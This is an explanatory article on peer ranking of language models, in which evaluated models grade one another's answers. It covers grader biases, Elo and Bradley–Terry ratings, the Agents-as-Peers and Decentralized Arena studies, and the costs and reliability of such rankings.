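# Peer ranking of language models: how evaluated models grade one another

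## What it means for models to grade one another

Peer ranking is a way of comparing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which the models grade one another. Every model answers the same set of tasks and then judges the other models' answers, and a formula combines the judgments into one ranking. The ranking places each model only relative to the others in the group, so the same model could get a different score in a different group.

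### A language model as judge

In the basic step, a researcher gives one large language model (LLM) a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and a set of instructions, and the model replies with a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this practice, which it called "LLM-as-a-judge". Its pairwise prompt shows a question and two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The model is told to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and end with one letter: A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. A script reads the letter and adds it to the tally. The neutral labels blind the grader to which model wrote which answer. The explanation is optional, and *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked for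 the letter alone.

Researchers turned to model judges because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply before the site reveals the models' names. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced the release of 100,000 votes. Even that is far too few for detailed questions. Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Decentralized Arena* that ranking thousands of models on thousands of skills would take millions or even billions of votes. A newly released model also has no votes to rank it by.

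Model verdicts are cheaper than human ones, and in 2023 they matched human verdicts better than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 two-part questions, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judge the answers too. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% for evenly matched models, where a ranking depends most on the judge, to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs.

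A fixed benchmark, meaning a set of questions with an answer key, needs no judge. But an answer key suits short, checkable answers and is of little use for grading an essay or a piece of advice. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, also point out that a public test can leak into the text on which developers train their models, so a good score may reflect memory, while outsiders can't check the results of a secret test. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, raise the same problem and have the models being evaluated write the questions as well as grade the answers.

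### The trouble with a single judge

Human grading was too slow and answer keys covered too few kinds of questions, so in 2023 and 2024 evaluators usually used one strong model, often GPT-4, to judge all the others, which made that model's preferences the standard.

Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its average mark from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They thought the model had quickly picked up a style that GPT-4 preferred, and that people might prefer too. With only one judge, it is hard to tell whether the answers had really become twice as useful.

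Some biases are clearly faults. Position bias is a grader's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 24%. Length bias is a tendency to favour the longer answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did so in 91% of cases when the extra length was just the same list reworded. A grader may also overrate its own answers, which researchers call self-preference.

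Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not fix these problems, because the judge is biased in the same direction each time. *FairJudge* (2026) notes that developers now use model judges in preference-based training as well as in evaluation, and Yin and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for one judge may fit their models to its biases.

### Outside panels and peers

An obvious remedy is to use several judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of diverse models in place of a single large one. Peer ranking also uses several judges, and it can use the same prompts and averaging as a panel. Unlike the models on an outside panel, however, its judges are also being ranked, so every verdict a model gives helps determine its own place.

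A grader's bias can improve its own rank even if the bias is unintended. Suppose a grader tends to undervalue terse answers and its closest rival writes tersely. The rival's score falls, and the grader moves up in the ranking. Most research on language models as graders concerns unintended biases like this. Margalit and colleagues, for instance, say they study systematic bias in graders, not strategic misreporting.

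The case for accepting graders with a stake in the ranking is that nobody has to name an authority in advance, and the quirks of many graders may partly cancel out. Each new contestant is also a new grader, so the supply of judgments grows with the field. Yin and colleagues base their scheme on this "wisdom of the crowds" argument. The argument is reasonable, but averaging removes only the errors that graders do not share. Margalit and colleagues caution that agreement among graders may come from common training data or common preferences, in which case adding graders would make a shared mistake look more certain.

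Peer grading comes from outside AI. Teachers of large online courses cannot mark thousands of essays, so students mark one another's. Walsh (2014), in *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment*, adds the case of grant applicants in a field so small that the only competent reviewers have also applied. Walsh warned that peers "may not be disinterested in the outcome". Most systems for students treat all assessors as equally credible and use the average or median of their marks, according to *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022). Walsh instead gave more weight to graders who had received high grades.

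That refinement resembles PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine. PageRank treats a link from one web page to another as a vote, and votes from highly ranked pages count for more. This is circular, since each rank depends on other ranks, but the equations have a solution. *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (2013) traces the method to citation analysis, which measures the standing of scholarly work by counting its citations.

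Both lines of work reached language models in 2023. That June, *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023) had all participating models examine and assess each other, expressly to avoid the bias of a single examiner. A month later, Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, drew on Walsh and on studies of classroom peer review to propose Peer Rank, in which models judge contests between models and those judgments are used to rank the judges. The groups of models have since grown and changed. Yin and colleagues ranked 66 models in 2025, and Margalit and colleagues used 12 in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

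### Marks, pairwise judgments and full rankings

A grader can give a mark, a pairwise judgment or a full ranking. A mark is a number given to one answer on its own. Margalit and colleagues use whole numbers from 1 to 10, where 7 to 9 means a mostly correct answer with small omissions and 1 to 3 means a mostly wrong or evasive one. In a pairwise judgment, the grader picks the better of two answers to the same task or declares a tie. In a full ranking, the grader puts all the answers to a task in order. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks all the answers to a question from best to worst, including its own, after they have been shuffled and stripped of names.

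Marks require the least grading, at one judgment per answer, but Zheng and colleagues observe that they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. Pairwise judgments are better at detecting small differences, but they require more grading, since 12 contestants form 66 pairs and 24 form 276. A full ranking compares many pairs in a single reply, but the grader has to read all the answers at once.

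A researcher can convert marks or rankings into pairwise results afterwards by counting the higher of two answers as the winner. If the marks come from a coarse scale, many pairs may tie and so have no winner. Margalit and colleagues extracted 254,195 pairs from their marks, and about 35% were ties.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Pairwise results need a further step, because a win over a strong opponent ought to count for more than a win over a weak one. The best-known solution is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the expected result. If A stands d points above B, A's expected score is

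1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half.

If A is rated 1100 and B 1000, A's expected score is 0.64, so A should win about 64 contests in 100. After each contest, the system moves both ratings in opposite directions by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 32, the value Margalit and colleagues chose, a win raises A's rating by 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and a loss lowers it by about 20.5. The expected score depends only on the gap between the ratings, so it would be the same for ratings of 2100 and 2000.

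Updating ratings after every contest makes the order of the contests matter. If two models start level and win one contest each, the later winner finishes about three points ahead. That makes some sense for a chess player whose form changes over the years, but none for a file of verdicts that can be read in any order. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, gives this dependence on order as its reason for using the Bradley–Terry model instead.

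The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, also assigns each contestant one number, its strength. The probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is A's strength minus B's. A computer fits the strengths to all the recorded results at once, choosing those that make the results as likely as possible (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025), whereas Elo updates ratings after each contest. Suppose that A has won 64 of 100 contests against B, with no ties. The best-fitting gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 64/36, about 0.575. Multiplying by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10, the conversion that *JudgeArena* (2026) uses, gives 100 points, the same gap as before. With more contestants, the fit is a compromise among all the results, and contests between A and B and between B and C also help to place A relative to C.

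One number per model cannot capture every pattern of wins and losses. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C beats A just as often, the best fit gives all three the same strength. The formulas are also the same whoever does the judging. *JudgeArena* takes 2,000 battles from an arena where people vote, has a language model judge them again, and compares the ratings of 20 contestants under the human and model verdicts.

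### A score matrix for three models

The win rate is a simpler summary than a rating. It is the number of contests a model won, counting ties as half, divided by the number it took part in. If a researcher keeps each grader's verdicts separate, the win rates form a score matrix with one row per grader and one column per contestant. Here is a constructed example in which three models, A, B and C, each judge every pair of answers, including pairs that contain their own.

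| | Contestant A | Contestant B | Contestant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Grader B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Grader C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.617 | 0.533 | 0.350 |

Each row holds the scores one grader gave to all the models, and each column holds the scores one contestant received. The 0.55 in the second row means that contestant A won 55% of its contests according to grader B. The diagonal, from 0.80 down to 0.60, holds the scores that the models gave themselves. All three ranked themselves first, but that alone does not prove bias, since one of them could be right.

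Each row sums to 1.5. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and grader A judges that it beats B on 70 of them and C on 90, while B beats C on 70. Each model has 200 contests. A wins 160, B wins 30 + 70 = 100, and C wins 10 + 30 = 40, which gives the 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 of the first row. The three pairs produce 300 points in all, one per pair per task, and 300 divided by 200 is 1.5. For n models the sum is n/2. A grader therefore can't raise one model's win rate without lowering another's, whereas a lenient grader giving marks out of 10 can raise every model's score.

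The last line of the table weights every grader equally. Contestant A's average is (0.80 + 0.55 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.617, and the same calculation gives 0.533 for B and 0.350 for C. These averages rank the contestants A, B, C, an order that appears only in grader A's own row.

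## A full round of mutual grading, step by step

The three-model example started with tasks already written and counted the marks that models gave themselves. In Agents-as-Peers, the models being ranked also write the questions, and a model's mark for its own answer doesn't affect its score. Margalit and colleagues called the system PeerRank in their first version, from February 2026, and renamed it in a revision. The work is a collaboration between Caura.ai, a company building a platform to connect businesses' AI tools, and Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel.

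The 12 models come from nine other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have two each, and xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Perplexity, Moonshot and Mistral have one each. The researchers ran the study through the companies' public interfaces on 25 January 2026.

### Writing the questions

Every model receives the same short prompt, a request for exactly 35 diverse questions "for testing AI capabilities". The model assigns each question to one of five categories: factual knowledge, reasoning or logic, current events, creative or open-ended tasks, and practical how-to. The twelve models write 420 questions in total and supply no answers with them. Nobody deletes poor questions, removes duplicates or balances the difficulty, because Margalit and colleagues want the models to define the test without a human curator.

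Adding a model changes the test, because a thirteenth model would bring 35 new questions that the other twelve would have to answer too. The researchers warn against comparing scores from separate runs and note that a group of uniformly weak models could give one another high marks.

### Answering with the same search results

All 12 models answer all 420 questions, including their own, in 200 words or fewer. For a question about current events, the software first searches the web and pastes extracts into the prompt. It uses one search service for the whole run, and the models cannot use their own browsing tools. Otherwise, a model could score well just because it had a better search engine. Even Sonar Pro, which Perplexity built around web search, gets the same extracts.

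The company's press release, *Caura.ai Introduces PeerRank* (2026), describes models that "answer with live internet access", but the protocol is narrower. Only 77 of the 420 questions are labeled as current events, and the models answered the rest from memory. A human annotator read the 77 and found that only 35 had a definite answer that required a search. Another 19 were about dated events from 2023 or 2024, a period the models' training data covers. The remaining 23 were open-ended requests, such as describing a recent development in space exploration.

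The researchers did not equalise how much hidden reasoning the models did before answering. On school mathematics problems used later in the study, Kimi K2.5 generated an average of 1,779 tokens (word fragments) for a visible answer of 253 characters, while GPT-5.2 generated 135 tokens for 335 characters. Some of the difference between two models may therefore come from how much computing each used per answer.

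### Marking under three regimes

Graders work without web search. Each grader sees a question and all the answers, including its own. It gives every answer a mark from 1 to 10, a reason of 8 to 20 words, and any warning labels that apply, such as "hallucination" or "evasive". Graders must put correctness before eloquence and give lower marks to answers with confident but unsupported names, dates or figures. Citations must not raise or lower the mark. On creative questions, graders consider coherence, usefulness and whether the answer followed the instructions.

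These marks are not fully independent of one another. The prompt instructs the grader to score each answer separately, but also to use at least three different marks when three or more answers differ in quality. A decent answer may therefore get a lower mark alongside stronger answers than it would get alone.

Turning off search gives all the graders the same evidence, but it also prevents them from checking claims about recent news. Most of the questions with both low marks and strong disagreement were about current events. Margalit and colleagues suspect that conflicting search results or invented facts in the answers caused this. Graders who did not know about recent events would produce the same pattern, and we cannot tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

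The models grade the full set of answers three times, under different conditions:

| Regime | Model names | Order of answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only | Visible | Random | Measures the effect of names |
| Blind only | Hidden | Fixed | Measures the effect of order |
| Shuffle and blind | Hidden | Random | Produces the ranking |

The study omits the fourth combination, visible names in a fixed order. This saves a good deal of grading, but the study cannot test whether a famous name helps more at the top of the list than further down. Blinding hides the names but not the writing style. The prompt tells graders not to guess who wrote what, but it cannot prevent them from doing so.

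In each regime, 12 graders each mark the 11 other models on 420 questions, so a complete run has 55,440 non-self judgments, but some marks are missing. Margalit and colleagues report how many peer marks seven of the models received, and the counts range from 4,224 to 4,298 out of a possible 4,620. So 7 to 9% of these models' marks were missing or unusable. If the gaps fall mainly on certain graders or on difficult questions, they will have skewed the averages slightly.

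Grading took up nearly all the running time. The models wrote their questions in under two minutes and answered them in about 35, but the three rounds of grading took 9 hours and 22 minutes. If one call to a model covers all the answers to a question, as the prompt implies, each regime needs 12 × 420 = 5,040 calls. With K models writing 35 questions each, a regime needs 35 × K² calls, because each new model adds both a grader and a batch of questions. Doubling the cohort to 24 would therefore quadruple the calls to 20,160 per regime, and each prompt would hold twice as many answers. If the total number of questions were fixed, the calls would only double.

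### From marks to a ranking

Write s(i, j, q) for the mark that grader i gives to contestant j's answer to question q. The peer score of contestant j is

P(j) = the average of s(i, j, q) over all questions q and all graders i except j.

Margalit and colleagues rank the models by this number, taken from the regime with hidden names and random order. They exclude self-ratings from the start, although it is debatable whether a model's own vote should count. The formula does not correct for harsh or lenient graders.

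Three further numbers measure what can push a score up or down:

Self contrast = the average of s(j, j, q) over all questions − P(j)

Identity contrast = P(j) with names visible and order random − P(j) with names hidden and order random

Presentation contrast = P(j) with names hidden and order fixed − P(j) with names hidden and order random

Suppose a model's peers give it an average of 8.4 in the ranking regime, 8.6 when they can see its name and 8.7 when the order is fixed, while it gives itself 9.0. Its self contrast is 0.6, its identity contrast 0.2 and its presentation contrast 0.3. The last two compare the same answers under different conditions, so they isolate the effect of the name or the order fairly well. The self contrast compares different graders, so a model that is lenient towards everyone will have a high one even if it does not favour itself.

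### The ranking and the graders' habits

Claude Opus 4.5 came first, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.2, according to *Caura.ai Introduces PeerRank*. The scores were close. For the seven models with published counts, peer marks averaged about 8.66 for GPT-5.2, 8.50 for Kimi K2.5, 8.37 for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.35 for DeepSeek's model, 8.34 for Mistral Large, 8.01 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.67 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

With gaps this small, the order of the answers could easily change the ranking. In the fixed order, the answer in the first slot gained 0.39 points on average, more than the 0.32 points between GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, while the answer in the ninth slot lost 0.12. If the order never changes, the same model gets the first-slot bonus on every question. Shuffling leaves the bias in each mark but spreads it across the models, so it mostly cancels in the averages.

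Better-known models also scored higher when graders could see which model had written an answer. Most models rated their own answers higher than their peers did, though a few rated them lower.

To see how far the graders agreed, Margalit and colleagues calculated the correlation between the marks of every pair of graders. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such relation. The average over the 66 pairs was 0.609. The graders evidently responded to something in common, but any one of them alone would have been unreliable. Correlation ignores severity, so a grader that always gave two points less than another would still have a correlation of 1 with it.

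Severity varied, and models that ranked higher tended to give lower marks. The correlation between a model's peer score and the average mark it gave to others is −0.685 in the revised text, compared with −0.755 in the first version. The researchers caution that this does not make the stricter graders more accurate. A small part of the pattern arises because models don't grade their own answers, so the best model never marks the best answers. With peer scores about one point apart, this could move a grader's average by only about a tenth of a point.

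Margalit and colleagues also converted the marks into wins and losses and computed Elo ratings. The rank correlation between the Elo ratings and the average marks, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.755. They call the two orderings essentially the same in one place but mention notable shifts for some models in another, and the second description fits the correlation better. The broad division into stronger and weaker models is probably reliable, but small differences in rank, such as fifth versus seventh, are less so.

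### Checking the marks against answer keys

Because graders can share a mistake, the researchers also ran the grading on two public tests with known answers. One of them, TruthfulQA, contains questions on which people often hold false beliefs. For 264 of these questions, each model chose a listed option and defended its choice in two or three sentences. The other models then graded these answers without seeing the answer key. Across the 12 models, peer score correlated with actual accuracy at 0.904, though this figure is quite uncertain with so few models.

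For the second test, the researchers took 611 school mathematics problems of medium or high difficulty from GSM8K. Here the correlation was 0.873. The rank correlations were 0.881 on TruthfulQA and 0.763 on GSM8K, where most of the models did so well that their accuracy differed little.

This is good evidence that the graders, as a group, could identify which models were right more often. But people wrote the questions in both tests, so the result doesn't show whether the 420 questions written by models make a good exam. It also has no bearing on the marks for a short story. Both tests are public, so some graders' training data may have included the correct answers.

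On TruthfulQA, the marks that models gave themselves correlated with accuracy at only 0.538. Margalit and colleagues conclude that models are much better at judging peers than at judging themselves. They may be right, but the comparison is uneven. Each peer score averages marks from 11 graders, and any two contestants share 10 of them. Each self-score comes from a single grader, different for each of the 12 contestants, so a strict model looks worse than a lenient one even if neither favours itself. A fairer test would compare the self-scores with scores from just one peer per contestant.

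### Letting contestants set the test

The older and simpler choice is to take the questions from outside the ranking procedure. Li and colleagues and *LLMs Judge Themselves* each use a set that is the same for every contestant, so no contestant can influence the questions in its own favor. But someone has to write the questions, and a fixed set becomes a less useful test once it leaks into training data.

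In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues had the grader write the questions. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 questions, ten in each of 1,000 subject areas taken from a list of Google search categories, and then graded eight other models on them. The argument for this design is that an examiner understands its own questions. In a pilot, GPT-4 had misjudged 18 of 100 answers to questions from an existing collection. Human experts who checked GPT-4's answers to 100 of its own questions found no errors.

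A test written only by GPT-4 is limited to its knowledge and the questions it happens to generate. Bai and colleagues had four models write questions on the same 20 subjects, then plotted the questions by similarity of meaning. Each model's questions fell in a somewhat different region, which suggests that questions from any single model leave gaps.

They therefore also tried a version with several examiners. ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Vicuna-13B each set 100 questions and graded the other three models' answers to them. No model answered its own questions, so none could benefit from having written them, but this meant that each model faced a different set of examiners. Claude gave full marks to 41 or 42% of the answers it graded, while the others gave full marks to between 92 and 100%. Because Claude was the only model that Claude did not grade, an average of 98.0% of its answers received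 full marks, against 77.3 to 79.6% for the other three. After the researchers rescaled each examiner's figures, Claude's lead almost vanished, with 99.7 for Claude and 97.8 to 99.3 for the rest.

In Agents-as-Peers, every model answers every question, so no model gets a harder set than another. The model that grades an answer is usually not the one that wrote the question. This reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, but it also means the grader may not know the correct answer. Models also answer the questions they wrote themselves, which may give them an advantage on those questions.

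There is some evidence that models do better on tests they write themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests with answer keys and then take them. They divided each model's accuracy by a reference group's average accuracy on the same test, to adjust for the test's difficulty, and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a test written by people. The ratio on the model's own test was higher by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, where 0.1 is a tenth of the reference group's average accuracy.

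Errors in the answer keys accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key is likely to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and gets credit for it. Choice of topic and style of wording accounted for the rest.

A model can gain an advantage from writing the test even when there is no answer key. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara and to translate them into English. An independent program scored the translations. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher among the three on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. Xu and colleagues trace much of this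 to repetitive writing in languages that the models know poorly, so the advantage is probably smaller for ordinary questions in English, but they also found self-bias on open-ended chat tasks.

Agents-as-Peers avoids the two largest sources of the problem, since there is no answer key and a model's mark for its own answer does not count. A small advantage is what one would expect, and that is what Margalit and colleagues found. Averaged over the 12 models, peers' marks were 0.039 points higher on a model's own questions than on other models' questions. The differences for individual models were much larger, and seven were statistically significant:

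| Contestant | Mark on own questions | Mark on others' questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.76 | 8.34 | +0.41 |
| Mistral Large | 8.63 | 8.31 | +0.32 |
| DeepSeek | 8.58 | 8.33 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.84 | 8.64 | +0.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.67 | 8.48 | +0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.79 | 8.03 | −0.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.23 | 7.70 | −0.47 |

(The differences come from unrounded marks.)

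The table's comparison does not adjust for question difficulty, so it cannot establish that models help or harm themselves by their choice of questions. If Grok wrote unusually hard questions, every model would score lower on them, and Grok's negative figure would not be evidence of a home disadvantage. Gemini 3 Pro's figure may likewise reflect easy questions. Yuan and colleagues guarded against this with their reference group. One could do the same here by using the public raw data to check how the other 11 models scored on each writer's questions.

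Even if the differences are real, they hardly affect the ranking. A model's own questions are one twelfth of the total, so Gemini 3 Pro's advantage of 0.41 adds only about 0.03 to its overall score. In a cohort of four it would add 0.10, which might move the model up a place or two when scores are this close. The comparison doesn't test whether a model's questions also suit other models from the same company.

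### Repeated and familiar questions

Nobody filters the questions, so some repeat. One human annotator read all 420 and found eleven that appeared word for word in the lists of two or more models. The puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes was in six models' lists, and a question about the capital of Australia was in five. The annotator also found 36 groups of reworded versions of the same task, including one group with seven ways of asking how to change a flat tyre. Merging the repeats left 346 distinct tasks.

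Repeated questions give some skills extra weight, which can favour a model indirectly. Advice on flat tyres counts seven times, and a model that is good at famous puzzles benefits. Margalit and colleagues argue that repetition favours no contestant, because all the models answer the same questions. The repeats were most common in reasoning and factual knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the repeats also make the results look more certain than they are, because the 420 answers contain less information than 420 independent answers would. They have released the annotations, so others can recompute the ranking on the 346 tasks.

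A second audit looked for questions copied from existing tests. The researchers used software that measured shared wording and similarity of meaning to compare all 420 questions with every question in TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To test the software, they planted five questions from each test among the 420, and it found them all. Among the original 420, it flagged five pairs as duplicates, but only one was a real copy, "What is the largest desert in the world?", which is also in TruthfulQA. In another pair, one question asked who won the American presidential election of 2024 and the other asked about 2032, a date chosen to make the question unanswerable.

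So the contestants did not simply reproduce those three tests. But the audit did not cover the open web, where the widget puzzle and the capital of Australia are easy to find, so a model may still be very familiar with questions that are missing from the benchmarks.

Answers to questions on reasoning and factual knowledge mostly received high marks with little disagreement, which Margalit and colleagues take as a sign that the cohort is near the ceiling on such tasks. It may only show that the models wrote easy questions, since the prompt asked for diverse questions and did not mention difficulty. Bai and colleagues had the same problem in 2023. On GPT-4's questions, Vicuna-13B earned full marks for 96.5% of its answers and ChatGPT for 99.3%. A clear gap appeared only when GPT-4 compared their answers side by side and preferred ChatGPT's 68% of the time.

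## Automated arenas, tournaments and discussions

Comparing models side by side becomes expensive as the group grows, so researchers have looked for ways to reach much the same ranking with fewer comparisons, or to learn more from each one.

### The cost of judging every pair

A group of n models forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the two models in a contest do not judge it, n − 2 graders remain, so k questions require

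k × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 judgments.

For large n this is close to n³k/2, so the work is on the order of n³k. Doubling the number of models multiplies the work by about eight, while doubling the number of questions only doubles it.

With 66 models, there are 2,145 pairs, each graded by the other 64 models. On 100 questions, that makes 13,728,000 judgments, or twice as many if every pair is shown in both orders to offset position bias. Li and colleagues paid about $20 in 2023 for GPT-4 to review 140 pairs of long answers. At that rate, 13.7 million reviews would cost about $2 million, though GPT-3.5 then cost only a twentieth to a thirtieth as much.

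In Peer Rank, the number of grading replies grows with the cube of the number of models. Its paper suggests using a fixed number of graders, either random models or the current leaders. Five graders per pair would reduce the total to about 1.07 million replies. Having each model rank all the answers at once, as in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, would take only 6,600 replies, but each prompt would have to hold 66 answers.

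### Inserting models by binary search

Yin and colleagues keep nearly all the graders and reduce the number of contests. Decentralized Arena starts with six seed models, each of which judges every contest between the others. The remaining models then join the ranked list one at a time. Each new model first competes against the model in the middle of the list, and all the other listed models vote on each question. If the new model wins more votes, it next competes against the middle model of the upper half. Otherwise, it competes against the middle model of the lower half. This repeats until only one position is left. With 50 models on the list, this binary search takes at most six contests instead of 50.

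The newcomer then competes again with its neighbours in the ranking, one above and one below in the main experiments, while the models outside this window judge. If the newcomer changes places, the window moves with it, and the contests repeat until the order stops changing. Finally, a statistical fit turns all the results into Elo scores, giving more weight to highly rated judges.

Yin and colleagues estimate that the binary search needs on the order of kn log n judgments. That figure covers inserting one model, since all n listed models judge each of its roughly log n contests. Building the whole list takes about n times as many judgments. For 66 models and 100 questions, the seed contests and binary searches need at most about 1.2 million judgments, still 91% fewer than the full design.

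The researchers ranked 66 models in nine areas, such as algebra, chemistry and social reasoning, and averaged the ranks. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.974, compared with 0.957 for 15 models and 0.967 for 30. MixEval, a test with an answer key and questions chosen to resemble real users' queries, had a correlation of 0.965 with Chatbot Arena on the models they share. The peer ranking's correlation was slightly higher, but the difference is too small to show that models need to grade one another to match human votes this closely.

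The savings are easier to see on the questions from MT-Bench, the 80-question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023:

| Version of Decentralized Arena | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search and re-ranking | 0.957 | 521,495 |
| Binary search only | 0.952 | 320,715 |
| Re-ranking only | 0.954 | 352,245 |
| Full design | 0.956 | 2,245,874 |

The two-stage method used less than a quarter of the judgments with no measurable loss. In mathematics, too, it matched the full design at 0.962, with about 808,000 judgments against 3.66 million. But the "full" design must have used fewer models, graders or questions than its name implies, because 66 models judging every pair on 80 questions would give about 11 million judgments. In a separate test of panel size, the largest panel had 26 graders, which the researchers describe as all the suitable open-source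 models. Perhaps the other models didn't grade in the comparison of the two designs either.

Re-ranking adds little accuracy for the extra comparisons it requires. One likely reason is that the binary search has already compared the new model with both of the models it ends up between, unless it lands at one end of the list. Suppose a model deserves third place out of 20 but loses to the tenth-place model, whose style suits the graders. The search sends it to the lower half, where it wins every contest and finishes eleventh. Re-ranking then compares it with the tenth-place model on the same questions, and it will probably lose again.

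Wider windows might help with such cases, but windows of two and three neighbours on each side scored 0.953 and 0.955 while using more judgments. Yin and colleagues used correlation with Chatbot Arena both to choose the window and the number of seed models and to measure success, so differences of a few thousandths could be luck.

They also shuffled the models' joining order five times. The average correlation with Chatbot Arena was again 0.957, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. This is reassuring, but two rankings can agree equally well with Chatbot Arena and still differ from each other, so comparing the five rankings directly would be a stricter test.

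### Choosing questions that agree with the average

Decentralized Arena also saves work by using fewer questions, about 100 in each area. To choose them, Yin and colleagues had 15 open-source models take part in a trial. They ranked the models separately on each candidate question, averaged the rankings, and kept the questions whose rankings agreed best with the average. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

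ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With five models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 6 × 2/120 = 0.9.

A test on MT-Bench compared methods of selecting 32 of the 80 questions. Selection by agreement gave the highest correlation with Chatbot Arena. Asking GPT-4 to choose did worse than choosing at random.

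The method removes some weak questions. For example, it rejected one about what the central dogma of molecular biology is and who named it. Most capable models can answer that, so the ranking of their answers depends largely on chance. The method kept a request for a five-step plan for a solar water-heating system, which leaves more room for real differences.

However, a question can also produce a ranking that differs from the average because it tests an unusual skill. Suppose 80 of 100 questions test clear explanation and 20 test careful calculation. If the models that explain best are mediocre at calculation, the 20 calculation questions will produce a different ranking, and a rule that keeps the 50 most typical questions may remove all 20. The remaining questions would produce more consistent rankings because they test fewer skills.

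Selecting within nine separate areas reduces this risk, since a calculation question then competes mainly with other calculation questions. It does not reduce a bias that most graders share. If most favour long answers, the questions where length matters most may look the most representative. Agreement with Chatbot Arena cannot show whether the selected questions are representative, because its overall ranking also averages away unusual strengths.

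A simple way to check whether a question's unusual ranking is useful or just noise would be to split the graders into two groups and have each rank the models on that question. If both groups produce the same unusual order, the question is measuring something, even if that is a shared bias, and a person should review it before it is dropped. If their orders differ, there is less reason to keep the question.

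### Finding the weakest of three

Decentralized Arena relies on a majority of many graders. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), from IBM Research, start with groups of three. Each model judges the other two, and a model that both of the others consider worse is the weakest. The intuition is that an expert and a reasonably informed person can both recognise a novice. With only two models, each could prefer itself, and there would be no third to break the tie.

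In the main experiments, software measured how similar each of the other two answers was to the judge's own, and the more similar one won. The judge therefore doesn't need to read or assess anything, and judging takes almost no extra computation once the answers exist. However, every judge favours models that write as it does.

The greedy version starts with any three models, drops the weakest and brings in the next model. If the votes don't identify a weakest model, it drops the one added last. After one pass through the list, the two remaining models take the top two places, in random order. The procedure repeats with the models that were dropped, and the model ranked first in the first pass decides the order within each later pair.

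The greedy version needs on the order of n² comparisons, which for 66 models is at most 3,200 per question. The full version makes three comparisons in each of the 45,760 groups of three, or 137,280 per question. Full mutual grading needs the same number, since every combination of two contestants and a judge is also a group of three. The full version then gives more weight to judges that win more of their own comparisons and recalculates until the scores settle.

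Dhurandhar and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for the weakest model to lose. Let the three models answer correctly on shares a_i, a_j and a_k of the questions, where a_k is the smallest, and suppose that no two models ever give the same wrong answer. Then the weakest model loses whenever

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1.

Suppose the stronger models are right 90% and 80% of the time. Even if the second is right on all of the 10% that the first gets wrong, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 70% of the questions. The third model can agree with either of them only on questions it gets right. If its accuracy is below 70%, the two stronger models must agree with each other more often than either agrees with the third, and both will vote against it.

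If two models may share a wrong answer on up to a fraction m of the questions, the condition becomes

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1 − m.

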